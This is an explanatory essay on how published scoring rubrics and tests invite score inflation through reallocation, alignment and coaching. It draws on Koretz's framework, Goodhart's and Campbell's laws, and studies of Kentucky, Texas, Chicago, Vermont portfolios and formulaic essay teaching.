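# Public Scoring Rubrics as Targets for AI-Optimized Submissions

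## How can a score rise when the work has not improved?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Many rubrics weight each criterion and describe weak, adequate and strong work for each. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, funders rank grant applications with them, and AI developers use them to score a model's answers during training. A rubric for a small research grant might give 40 points for the method, 30 for the importance of the question, 20 for the applicant's record and 10 for the budget.

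Evaluators often publish their rubrics, with good reason. Applicants can find out what a panel wants without having a friend on it, students know what to work on before they start, and two reviewers who score against the same list should disagree less than two who each follow their own taste. But people can also learn from a public rubric how to get a higher score without doing better work. Specialists in educational testing were writing about this problem decades before chatbots could help with applications, and they have developed precise terms for it.

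### What a score stands for

Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, has done much of that work. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine publisher who wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, by the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), cites the book's figure that a typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words. A test has room for perhaps 40. The publisher uses those 40 as a sample to draw a conclusion about the domain, meaning the whole body of skill or quality that the score should stand for. This works reasonably well if the words are carefully chosen. If the publisher replaces "feckless" with the equally difficult "parsimonious", a few applicants' scores go up or down, but the average stays the same.

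Now suppose that someone obtains the test and gives every applicant a short lesson on the 40 words beforehand. Most applicants score high, and those who listened beat those who did not, regardless of the size of their vocabularies. The publisher's ranking no longer reflects vocabulary, although the test itself has not changed. An applicant who knew none of the 40 words and learned them all has added less than half of one percent to a vocabulary of 11,000.

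This is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the skill or quality they are meant to measure. Some of the learning can still be real, since the applicants did pick up a few words. The definition also explains why Koretz applies the word "valid" to the conclusions people draw from a score and never to the test itself. A good statistics exam supports a conclusion about how well a student knows statistics, but only a weak one about the student's mathematics in general.

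A rubric is a sample in much the same sense. A good research proposal has many virtues. The four lines of the grant rubric above cover some of them, and the descriptions under each line list a few visible signs of those virtues. In an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, Koretz points out that preparation can inflate scores only where the content, format or scoring is somewhat predictable. Students usually have to guess at the next test from old ones, but an applicant with the published rubric already knows the criteria, which makes the rubric more vulnerable to inflation.

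### Which kinds of preparation bring real gains

Koretz sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Advocates of testing hope that teachers will find better methods, spend more time teaching and work harder. Up to a point, these three produce real learning, which also shows up on other tests and outside school. A fourth kind, cheating, raises scores without teaching anything. The other three, reallocation, alignment and coaching, can produce real gains, score inflation or both.

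Reallocation means moving time and effort toward what the test covers. Sometimes this is right. If ninth graders do badly on basic equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations. But scores inflate when that time comes from untested material that also matters to the domain.

Suppose a domain consists of 40 equally important skills, and a test covers 10 of them. A student has mastered half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones, so her score of 50% accurately reflects her mastery of the domain. Her teacher then shifts lessons toward the tested skills.

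| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tested skills mastered (of 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Untested skills mastered (of 30) | 15 | 12 |
| Whole domain mastered (of 40) | 20 | 20 |
| Score on the test | 50% | 80% |

The student's score has risen by 30 points, but she has mastered the same number of skills as before. Anyone who reads the 80% in the old way will conclude that she has mastered 32 of the 40 skills, when she has mastered only 20. No single answer on the test is misleading, because she has mastered eight of the ten tested skills. The mistake is treating those ten skills as representative of all 40.

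The score would overstate the student's progress even if she had not lost the three untested skills, so that loss is not the main problem. If the teacher had found extra time and the student had kept all 15 untested skills, she would have mastered 23 of 40 skills, a real gain of 7.5 percentage points, but her score would still have risen by 30. The overstatement is smaller if the tested skills matter much more than the rest. Suppose they carry three-quarters of the total weight. Then the original shift, with three skills gained and three lost, raises her weighted mastery from 50% to 70%. In that case the teacher was right to make the shift, and the score exaggerates the gain by only 10 points.

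Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, puts this in a general form. He treats a test as a bundle of "performance elements", a term that takes in everything about the test that affects both the result and the conclusion people draw from it. Each element has a test weight, which is how strongly the score responds to it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion. If p₁, p₂ and so on are a student's performance on each element, one can write his idea as two sums:

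score = t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + …

quality = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …

where the t's are test weights and the v's are inference weights. A person who wants a higher score has a reason to work on whatever has a large t, regardless of its v. The points printed on a public rubric are, near enough, a list of the t's. Hardly anyone writes down the v's.

### Why alignment does not prevent inflation

A natural reply is that evaluators should write better tests, since teaching to a test does no harm if everything on it is worth knowing. In a passage that Eduwonkette quotes from his book, Koretz recalls a school principal who made this argument at Harvard. She said that her state's test measured important knowledge and skills, so if her teachers taught to it, her students would learn important things. The policy behind her argument is called alignment. Officials match the test to published standards for what students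 should learn, and teachers match their lessons to both.

Koretz called the argument nonsense and described alignment as "just reallocation by another name". The 40-skill example supports him. Even if all 40 skills are in the official standards and the ten chosen for the test are excellent ones, the score still rises from 50% to 80% while mastery of the domain does not change. Alignment can ensure that everything on the test belongs to the domain, but the test can still omit parts of the domain that matter.

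Real tests leave out a lot. Koretz looked at two of New York's eighth-grade algebra standards, which the state's curriculum document did not rank by importance. Over four years, the state tested one, on angles formed by parallel and intersecting lines, six times. It never tested the other, on representing numerical information arithmetically, algebraically and graphically. The tests were also narrow within single standards. New York set 12 questions in five years on applying percentages to such things as tax, interest and sale prices. In 11 of them, students received a starting amount and a percentage and had to find either the product or the new total.

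The standards may also cover less than people want to know about students. Koretz imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, at a time when each had its own standards. The employer would hardly expect three different kinds of mathematical competence.

Koretz grants that alignment has some merit, since effort is better spent on material that someone has judged valuable than on trivia. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, the education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2003) sees no great harm in teaching to a test's content if the test covers the full domain of the curriculum. But she adds that officials can align a test with a narrow subset of the curriculum and still call it aligned. Kentucky built its testing program on standards, yet it had some of the most serious score inflation on record. In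 *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) therefore concludes that policymakers cannot rely on alignment alone. He asks them to redesign tests to limit inflation, set targets that schools can reach, use several measures and restore a role for professional judgment.

### Coaching

Coaching is teaching that exploits details of a test or rubric that do not matter to the domain, such as question layout or a quirk in the scoring rules. Suppose a decimal addition test always stacks the numbers vertically, and teachers drill their students only in that layout. The students might get 85% right on the test but only 45% when the same numbers are written side by side. Anyone who understands decimals can turn the second layout into the first by lining up the decimal points, so students who cannot do this know less than the 85% suggests. Coaching may not explain the whole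 gap, because the horizontal layout requires an extra step and may be harder for anyone.

A randomized experiment by Marilyn Koczor, reported by Shepard, addresses that objection. Koczor trained some students only to convert Roman numerals to Arabic ones and others only to do the reverse. She then tested a random half of each group in the direction they had practiced and the other half in the opposite direction. Students tested in the unpracticed direction scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower. A difference in difficulty between the two directions cannot easily explain the drop, because each was familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other.

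Coaching distorts a score differently from reallocation because a coached student may not have mastered even the skill being tested, whereas the student in the 40-skill example had mastered all eight of her tested skills. Koretz mentions a test-preparation book in Massachusetts that suggested memorizing common ratios for the sides of a right triangle, such as 3:4:5. A student who does this can answer some questions about the Pythagorean theorem without knowing how to use it. For essays, Shepard cites the advice to "add paragraph breaks anywhere", on the theory that scorers read too quickly to notice whether the breaks make sense.

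A little coaching can make a score more accurate. Young children who have never filled in bubbles on an answer sheet need a few minutes of practice, or their scores will understate what they know. Similarly, a first-time grant applicant may need to learn what a funder means by "work plan." In *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, Barker (2019) reports Koretz's rule that coaching inflates scores if it raises performance above the level students would reach with different test-specific details.

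Evaluators have reasons not to change those details more often. Reusing an old question as a template is cheaper than writing a new one, and parents and teachers protest when a test surprises them. Similar questions also make scores easier to compare from year to year. The result, in Koretz's words, is "more precise but often badly misleading estimates of achievement". Rubrics create the same problem, since evaluators adopt them partly for consistency, and consistent scoring rules are easier to exploit.

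### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is one of two well-known laws that describe the general pattern. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated it, intending it as a joke, in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney that year. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. Goodhart was referring to the statistical relationships that central banks used to steer the money supply. In a recollection that the blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces, he explains that the economic shocks of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the ones the authorities had chosen as targets.

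Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, stated his law in the same decade: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the process they wanted to monitor. One of his examples is the share of crimes a police department solves. Where officials judged departments by this figure, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell also applied the law to schools, where he thought achievement tests could be valuable while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost their value and harmed education once the scores became the goal.

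Goodhart's law is about prediction. Even if a rubric reliably picked out the best proposals while applicants knew nothing about it, it may not do so after publication. Similarly, the testing handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) accepts that evidence of validity from low-stakes testing is inadequate for high-stakes conditions. Campbell adds that the corruption grows with the importance of the decisions and that it damages the work as well as the measure. In the 40-skill example, Goodhart's law covers the 80% that no longer means what it used to, while Campbell's also covers the three untested skills that the student lost. The stakes need not involve money or jobs. Koretz told Barker that it is enough for teachers to believe that scores are what will matter for them.

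E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized testing, made much the same point about tests in 1951, in a passage that Koretz quotes. He warned that continued wide use of a test would weaken its correlation with the real goal, because the behavior it measured would become the true object of teaching. Neither his warning nor the two laws give a rate. A score under pressure may drift a little or a great deal, and nobody can tell which from the score alone, because the student's 80% would look the same if she had mastered 32 skills.

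## How large has score inflation been in school testing?

To measure score inflation, researchers need an audit measure, a second measure of the same domain that nobody has prepared for. If students have really learned more, much of their gain on the original test should also appear on the audit measure. School districts have been reluctant to allow this comparison. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, could not name the district they studied or its tests, and another district withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences.

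### A district that changed its test

The large, poor, urban district gave its third graders a commercial multiple-choice test every spring and published each school's median score. In 1987 it switched from a test that the researchers call Test C to another, Test B. The median school's mathematics score fell that year by about half a school year. By 1990 it appeared to have recovered, to slightly above its 1986 level.

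That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools. In mathematics, the median school scored about four academic months lower than in 1986, when teachers were still preparing students for that test (a school year counts as ten academic months). The median was also about six months below the 1990 median on Test B, after the researchers adjusted for the different ages of the two tests' national norms. The mean gap between Test B and Test C was nearly eight months, because a few schools did far worse on Test C, including one that scored three years and three months lower.

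The researchers chose classrooms at random within each school and corrected for differences between those classrooms and the rest of the school. They also looked at individual students who took Test B and then a second test. The table gives these students' national percentile ranks (medians in the first two rows, means in the third).

| Second test | Mathematics: Test B, then second test | Reading: Test B, then second test |
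|---|---|---|
| Another form of Test B | 78, 78 | 57, 55 |
| Test C | 67, 51 | 42, 38 |
| New test matched to Test B's content | 61, 46 | 42, 35 |

The first row is evidence against low effort as the explanation for the lower scores, even though third graders had little reason to work hard on a test that researchers brought in. About 135 students took another form of Test B with no consequences attached, and their scores stayed within two percentile points of the official ones. Practice on the official test could have hidden some loss of effort, and the researchers concede that they cannot separate the two effects. But for low effort to explain the whole mathematics gap, practice would have to have raised scores by about 15 percentile points.

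Perhaps Test C simply covered different mathematics. The third row helps here, because the researchers wrote that test to match Test B's content, using open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. Such questions are harder, so the researchers first used students in two other districts to work out which scores on the new test corresponded to which scores on Test B. Even after that correction, students in the district under study scored 15 points lower in mathematics. Near the middle of the scale, that is about 0.4 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests.)

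The gap in reading was smaller, and students who took both commercial tests did almost as well on Test C as on Test B. But the median school's reading score had risen by only one month in the three years after the switch, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

In Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), Koretz said there was "only one possible explanation": teachers had tailored their lessons closely to the district's test. One grade in one district is limited evidence for such a firm conclusion, and he and his colleagues called the findings preliminary.

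### Kentucky's essays and portfolios

Koretz also told the newspaper that replacing multiple-choice tests might not help. An assessment built on essays or practical tasks can include only a few of them, and a student's performance on one poorly predicts performance on the next. Teachers would have fewer tasks to prepare students for.

Kentucky's testing program, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), used essays, performance tasks and portfolios, and the state rewarded or penalized schools largely according to changes in their scores. Because scorers had to judge open-ended work, KIRIS was closer to a grant competition than the urban district's test was.

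Koretz and Barron (1999), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, mainly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) to check gains on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test. NAEP is a federal test given to samples of students, and schools gain nothing from a high score. According to *Is the No Child Left Behind Act Working?* (Fuller, Gesicki and colleagues, 2006), Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose by three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but did not change on NAEP. In mathematics, Kentucky's NAEP gains were about a quarter the size of its KIRIS gains. Other states made similar NAEP gains without KIRIS, so the program may not have caused even these smaller gains.

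High school students also made large gains on KIRIS. Their scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, showed no matching rise in reading or mathematics, and in science they rose only a fifth as much.

Coaching is a better explanation for the NAEP gap than different content or generous passing marks. Different content is a weak explanation because Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly around NAEP's frameworks. Fuller and colleagues suspect that the state's passing marks played a role. A generous passing mark can raise the percentage of students whom a state calls proficient, but it should not move an average by three-quarters of a standard deviation. Schools with large KIRIS gains tended to do unusually well on reused questions compared with new ones, which suggests coaching, though Koretz and Barron found this kind of evidence more ambiguous than the comparison with other tests. Teachers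 surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) also attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading average later rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. The gain was disputed because the 1998 average excluded students with disabilities or limited English who made up 8.9% of the sample by weight, up from 3.9% in 1994. The researcher Lauress Wise used KIRIS scores to estimate the effect of excluding them, and federal officials then announced that the gain was statistically significant after all (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). The real progress was therefore much smaller than the KIRIS gains of 1992 to 1994 and came after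 them.

### Texas and Chicago

Texas attached heavier consequences to its test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Students had to pass it to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rise with NAEP scores.

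Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS, the Texas state test, rose by 0.31 standard deviations for white students, 0.39 for Hispanic students and 0.49 for black students. On NAEP, the state's gains were 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about the same as in the rest of the country. Taken at face value, the TAAS gains were larger than the effect of small classes in a well-known Tennessee experiment, which raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

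In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than students nationwide. TAAS scores rose much more than that over a slightly later period. Texas students had learned a good deal of mathematics, but TAAS scores overstated how much.

The exaggeration varied between groups of students. By 1998, the gap between black and white students on TAAS was about half as large as on NAEP, and it was shrinking on TAAS while growing slightly on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on narrow test preparation. TAAS may also have been too easy for the strongest students, which would have narrowed the gap at the top.

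The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students had taken TAAS. School averages on these three tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But the correlation between school averages on TAAS mathematics and on the researchers' mathematics test was 0.02, compared with 0.46 for individual students' scores. In these schools, TAAS scores were some guide to which students were stronger at mathematics but almost no guide to which schools were. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers decline to generalize from them. However, the result is what one would expect if some schools prepared much more narrowly than others. In a competition, this matters more than a general rise in scores, because a judge can correct for scores that are all ten points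 too high but not for entries ranked in the wrong order.

In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob found a similar split in Chicago. After the city attached consequences to its test, math and reading scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends and other large Midwestern cities. Younger students made no such gains on a low-stakes state exam. Jacob traced the rise to test-specific skills and greater effort. He also found that teachers placed more students in special education, preemptively held more students back a grade, and gave less attention to science and social studies.

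### State scores and NAEP since No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended this pressure to every state. It required states to aim for all students to be proficient by 2014, with penalties that grew each year a school missed its targets. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes how policy later eased. Since 2015, a successor law has required states to intervene mainly in the lowest-scoring 5% of schools, high schools with low graduation rates and schools where particular groups of students do badly.

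In 2003, Alabama reported that 77% of its fourth graders were proficient readers, while the figure on NAEP was 22%. That gap alone is not evidence of score inflation, because Alabama may have set a lower passing mark. Comparing changes over time is more useful. Fuller and colleagues did this for 12 states between 1992 and 2005 and found that state tests exaggerated the yearly rate of improvement.

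*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives the broadest recent estimate. It compares 750 two-year changes in state scores with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, in reading and mathematics for grades 4 and 8. On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. The paper also cites two earlier estimates, by Ho and by Jacob, both 0.08. The next table lists these estimates alongside those for Kentucky and Texas, with the four-year Texas gap halved to give a two-year figure.

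| Setting | State gain minus NAEP gain, per two years |
|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–1994 | 0.75 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–1998 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Four states, 1990s | 0.08 |
| 26 states, 2003–2005 | 0.08 |
| States with usable data, 2009–2024 | 0.05 |

Kentucky, the most famous case, is far from typical. A gap of 0.05 is small, although it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over ten years if a state kept the same test. Many states changed tests, and only 64% of the possible two-year comparisons had a state scale that stayed comparable. When a state introduces a new test, scores usually drop and then start rising again, as they did in the urban district in 1987.

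State tests follow state curricula, so some of the 0.05 may reflect real progress on material that NAEP does not cover. After adjusting for measurement error, Reardon and colleagues put the correlation between state and NAEP trends at 0.74 to 0.83. States where scores rose most on the state test were generally those where NAEP scores rose most too.

There is also evidence that pressure produced some real learning. Loveless (2005), in *Test Based Accountability*, describes a study by Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, who rated how strongly each state held its schools to account. Between 1996 and 2000, the share of eighth graders with at least basic mathematics skills on NAEP rose more in states with stronger systems. The result held for white, black and Hispanic students, and after correcting for students whom states had excluded from NAEP. An evaluator could reasonably accept some score inflation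 in exchange for real learning.

### Phelps's objections

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), Richard Phelps, a testing researcher who has worked in test development, blames these results on lax security and cheating and rejects the usual explanation. He starts from the work of John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who reported in 1987 that every state claimed elementary school scores above the national average. All but one of the tests in Cannell's data carried no formal consequences for students, teachers or schools. Schools often gave these tests themselves and reused the same questions for years, and teachers could look at the booklets beforehand. Tests with serious consequences usually had tighter security. If Phelps is right, high stakes do not cause inflation and may prevent it.

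Phelps's own statistics give this limited support. He compared 20 states and found somewhat less inflation where high-stakes tests existed, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Test security did not predict inflation, and the estimate pointed slightly in the wrong direction. Phelps admits that the data are too poor to test the idea well, since a state could describe the security of one test and report scores from another. His strongest predictor was a low NAEP score. But he had subtracted each state's NAEP advantage when calculating its inflation, which would tend to produce that result even if low-scoring states inflated no more than others.

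The disagreement is partly about what counts as "stakes". Phelps counts only consequences written into law or regulations, while Koretz and his colleagues also counted the pressure of published results. Cannell's data suggest that publicity can be enough to inflate scores. This offers little reassurance to people who run competitions, where every applicant knows the stakes.

Phelps objects that nobody can replicate the 1991 study while the district and its tests remain secret, which is a fair complaint. He also argues that students try harder on tests that count, so if they did just as well on the unofficial form of Test B, the official form cannot have had real stakes. But the pressure in that district fell on schools and teachers, so eight-year-olds may have tried equally hard on both. The comparison between the two forms also makes it unlikely that teachers had leaked the answers, because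 memorized answers would have been little use on another form.

He makes a stronger point when he asks why two tests by different publishers should give the same result. Third-grade mathematics differs from one curriculum to another, and the district's curriculum may have changed between 1986 and 1990. This weakens the comparisons with Test C more than the comparison with the new test, which the researchers matched to Test B's content.

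Low effort is also a poor explanation for the gaps between state tests and NAEP. Students may try less on NAEP, but as Klein and colleagues point out, this affects the trend only if their effort changes over the years. Phelps, in *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, also describes NAEP as one of the few no-stakes tests that outsiders give under tight security. Cheating on the state tests is harder to rule out. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own students, and some cases of cheating were documented, but the state used new questions each year, so teachers could not simply drill students on last year's answers. The gaps in Texas and Kentucky therefore hold up against Phelps's criticism, but nobody knows how much of them came from cheating rather than from coaching or reallocation.

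Phelps prefers to remedy inflation with secure tests whose questions change. He says Chile's university admission test, which trained outsiders administer and which changes completely every year, has never shown inflation, but he gives no scores to support this. An evaluator who publishes a rubric has already given up most of the protection such tests provide.

Phelps is right that the evidence is more limited than its reputation suggests. The studies that gave students a second test covered one urban district and 20 Texas schools, all in the 1990s. As late as 2016, Jennifer Jennings and Douglas Lauen wrote that no study had examined how pressure from No Child Left Behind affected "multiple tests taken by the same students". Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* quotes that statement and objects that such studies do not control for how schools administer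 the tests. The newer national comparisons cover many more students, but they cannot separate inflation from other differences between tests. Nearly all the evidence is American. It shows that large inflation can happen, including on essays and portfolios, but it cannot predict how much scores on a particular test or rubric will be inflated.

### Why SAT coaching has such small effects

Research on commercial coaching for the SAT, the main American college admissions test, seems to be evidence against large score inflation. Companies have sold this coaching for decades to customers with strong reasons to want higher scores. Yet Betsy Becker's 1990 review, which Phelps cites, found an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics across 21 published comparisons, or about 9 and 16 points on sections scored from 200 to 800.

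*Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023) looked for large coaching effects among 120,384 students who took the SAT or its practice version, the PSAT, in each of grades 9 to 12. The researchers reasoned that families would rarely pay for coaching until the SAT itself. If effective coaching were common among wealthier students, their scores should have risen unusually fast between grades 10 and 12. But scores improved at similar rates in the earlier and later periods, and 3.4% of students from high-status families and 1.1% from low-status families made larger gains than expected. The College Board, which owns the SAT, funded the work.

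The study is good evidence against the idea that most rich students buy huge score increases. It is weaker evidence about score inflation because it had no audit measure. A small boost that nearly everyone received would not make anyone stand out, and ordinary growth between grades would hide it. Family status is also an indirect measure of who had coaching.

Schools can also do far more than a coaching company, because a coaching course lasts a few weeks while a school controls what students do all day for years. Phelps himself cites research by Samuel Messick and Ann Jungeblut showing that the study time needed for much larger SAT gains quickly approaches that of full-time schooling. Schools already have that much time, which a coaching company cannot ask for. They can reallocate it on a scale that no evening course can match, by dropping science for a term or teaching only the kinds of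 percentage problem that appear on the test.

The two sets of numbers are also closer than they appear. The typical gap between state tests and NAEP, 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations every two years, is smaller than Becker's average effect for SAT mathematics. The large figures come from places such as Kentucky, where whole schools changed their teaching to suit one assessment.

Even small effects can matter in a competition. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and the top 10% of applicants win. If one applicant, otherwise no different from the rest, gains 0.16 standard deviations while her rivals gain nothing, her chance of winning rises from 10% to about 13%. With a gain of 0.4, the size of the mathematics gap in the 1991 study, it rises to about 19%.

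## What happens when teachers and students work to the rubric?

In the late 1980s, Vermont officials wanted a state assessment that would avoid the distortions that conventional testing seemed to have caused elsewhere. They built it around portfolios of students' work in mathematics and writing, which volunteer teachers scored with common rubrics (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, 1994). The designers wanted the assessment to encourage good teaching, so they hoped teachers would follow the rubrics.

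### Vermont's mathematics portfolios

*Portfolio-Driven Reform* (Stecher and Mitchell, 1995) examines how this affected fourth-grade mathematics lessons. Each student's final portfolio held five to seven of the year's best pieces, and teachers from other classrooms scored every piece from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Four criteria covered problem solving: understanding the problem, choosing an approach, explaining decisions along the way and extending the result. The other three covered communication: mathematical language, representations such as graphs and tables, and overall presentation.

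The researchers drew 20 schools at random from across the range of test scores and recruited one teacher from each. In the 1993–94 school year, each teacher completed a written survey and an hour-long telephone interview. The seven problem-solving skills that teachers most often listed teaching were all in the rubric, including making a table, drawing a diagram and looking for alternative approaches. Working backwards and guess-and-check, which are also standard problem-solving methods, came lower on the list.

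The rubric also affected which problems students saw. Three-quarters of the teachers said they assigned a task only if it was likely to address most or all of the seven criteria, which ruled out some useful problems. Stecher and Mitchell asked the teachers to compare two tasks. In one, students find a city's average high and low temperatures over ten days. In the other, they throw two dice 100 times, tally the sums and write about the pattern. Only 45% thought the dice task was better for teaching, but 75% expected it to produce higher-scoring work. Teachers who choose tasks for their likely scores will therefore choose the dice task more often than teachers who choose tasks for what students learn.

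A quarter of the teachers "pretaught", meaning that they gave students a similar but simpler problem first. In one portfolio task, students had to decide how many raisins are in a box, given the different numbers that a class had counted. A teacher who planned to assign it on Friday might have students collect data on their pencil lengths on Monday. This is sensible teaching, but with enough rehearsal the raisin task becomes a routine exercise rather than a problem, which most of the teachers defined as a question whose answer is not immediately evident. A scorer who sees only the finished piece cannot tell how much rehearsal came before it or how much help the student had. Seventy percent of the teachers said they gave individual help to students who needed it.

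One teacher summed up the rubric's influence: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

The teachers also described large benefits. Problem solving had not been prominent in Vermont's mathematics lessons before, and all the teachers now gave it more emphasis. About 85% had added specific problem-solving skills to their teaching because of the portfolios. One said that she used to rush in when students got stuck and now gave them time to think. The rubric also gave teachers concrete things to look for, which many needed, since 40% struggled to define problem solving. Principals seemed to value the program too. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues found that in 1993 more than 70% of principals said portfolios had spread beyond the grades and subjects the state required.

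Stecher and Mitchell's evidence is what 20 teachers said about their own lessons. This is good evidence of reallocation, because the teachers described choosing skills and tasks by the rubric, and formal stakes were low at the time. Stecher and Mitchell did not measure score inflation, which would have required a second measure of students' mathematics. The teachers' accounts also do not show whether students lost anything important. Three teachers suspected that the rubric missed valuable kinds of problem solving, but they could not say exactly which.

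Better agreement among scorers would not have settled that question, because two scorers can agree perfectly about a piece that the student had rehearsed all week. Agreement did improve between 1992 and 1993, when the correlation between two scorers' total marks for the same mathematics portfolio rose from 0.60 to 0.72 in grade 4 and from 0.53 to 0.79 in grade 8.

### Formulaic essays and criteria compliance

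Critics worried that writing teachers would train students to produce whatever scorers could easily recognize. In *Writing to the Rubric*, Mabry (1999) accepted that standardized writing assessments help scorers agree and make schools easier to compare, but argued that standardized writing is not good writing, because good writing requires individual expression.

For *The Testing Trap*, Hillocks (2002) interviewed more than 300 teachers and administrators about state writing tests. He chose five states with very different tests: Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. According to *Testing the Tests*, a review of the book, this contrast let him see how each test shaped the idea of good writing in its state. He told Education Week (2001) that teachers in certain states taught "the infamous five-paragraph essay" because of the assessment.

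ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* describes a very detailed version of the formula. Each of three body paragraphs opens with a topic sentence and continues with four or five sentences of discussion, including one compound sentence. The last sentence of the paragraph connects to the thesis, and the essay's conclusion restates the thesis and the prompt. In a later review of research, Hillocks adds that assessments imposed such forms even on stories, which they may not suit, and that lessons came to favor mastering a form over generating ideas.

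His interviews are better evidence about teaching than about students' writing. The five-paragraph essay is older than these tests, and a student who could not otherwise organize an essay may write a clearer one with the formula. The formula mainly harms students who could have done better without it and readers who want to know which students have something to say.

*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the broader case against explicit criteria made by two education researchers, Harry Torrance of Britain and Royce Sadler of Australia. Torrance fears that students will turn to "criteria compliance", using surface strategies to satisfy the criteria instead of thinking for themselves. Sadler argues that no list of criteria can capture an expert's judgment of a whole piece of work, and that words alone cannot convey a standard to someone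 who does not already grasp it. He proposes that students learn what quality is by judging many real examples.

*The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (Andrade, 2001) contains small examples of both problems, although Andrade was testing whether rubrics help. She worked with 242 eighth graders in California, some of whom received a rubric before each of three essays. One rubric called for words that were "striking but natural" and warned against trying too hard to impress. Asked later what earns an A, a student who had received the rubrics mentioned "big words". To reach the top level on an essay about a journey, students had to draw a general lesson from the trip, and many added one at the end as an afterthought. Andrade called some of these attempts "clunky" but thought the students were learning about writing by making them.

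### A point for restating the question

Some rubrics give credit for repeating the question. In *MS PBA Full Rubric 2018* (2018), from the American charter school network Achievement First, a thesis at two of the middle levels "may just be a topic sentence that restates the prompt". To score higher, a fifth grader must make a claim that evidence could support. Jonsson and colleagues describe a middle-school science rubric that made restating the question a separate criterion.

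A rubric may reward restating the question because a student who does so has usually read it, and her answer makes sense on its own. But a student can copy the question without understanding it. Suppose a teacher marks science answers out of five, with one point for restating the question, and half the class already earns that point. The teacher then tells everyone to begin by copying out the question. The class average rises by half a point, or 10% of the marks, though nobody has learned any science. The point also stops distinguishing between students, because everyone now has it. In Koretz's terms, this criterion has a large test weight and almost no inference weight.

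Rubric writers can close this loophole. Vermont's scorers were told to ignore mathematical language that came from the problem itself, so a student who only repeated its words stayed at the lowest level for language. Anticipating every answer that deserves credit is harder. An exam grader writing in Education Week (2015) recalled a question that asked students to draw a bar graph of a study's results. Graders were told to give no credit to anyone who drew two graphs. One student drew two, both correct, and explained why. Under such a rule, a student who had memorized the expected format could earn the credit without understanding the study.

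### Automated essay scoring before generative AI

Starting in 1999, the testing organization ETS used a program called e-rater, alongside a human reader, to score essays on a business school admissions test. To build it, ETS had people score sample essays and looked for measurable features that predicted the scores. These included varied sentence structure, vocabulary related to the topic, and phrases that mark the steps of an argument, such as "in conclusion". Good essays tend to have these features, but bad essays can have them too.

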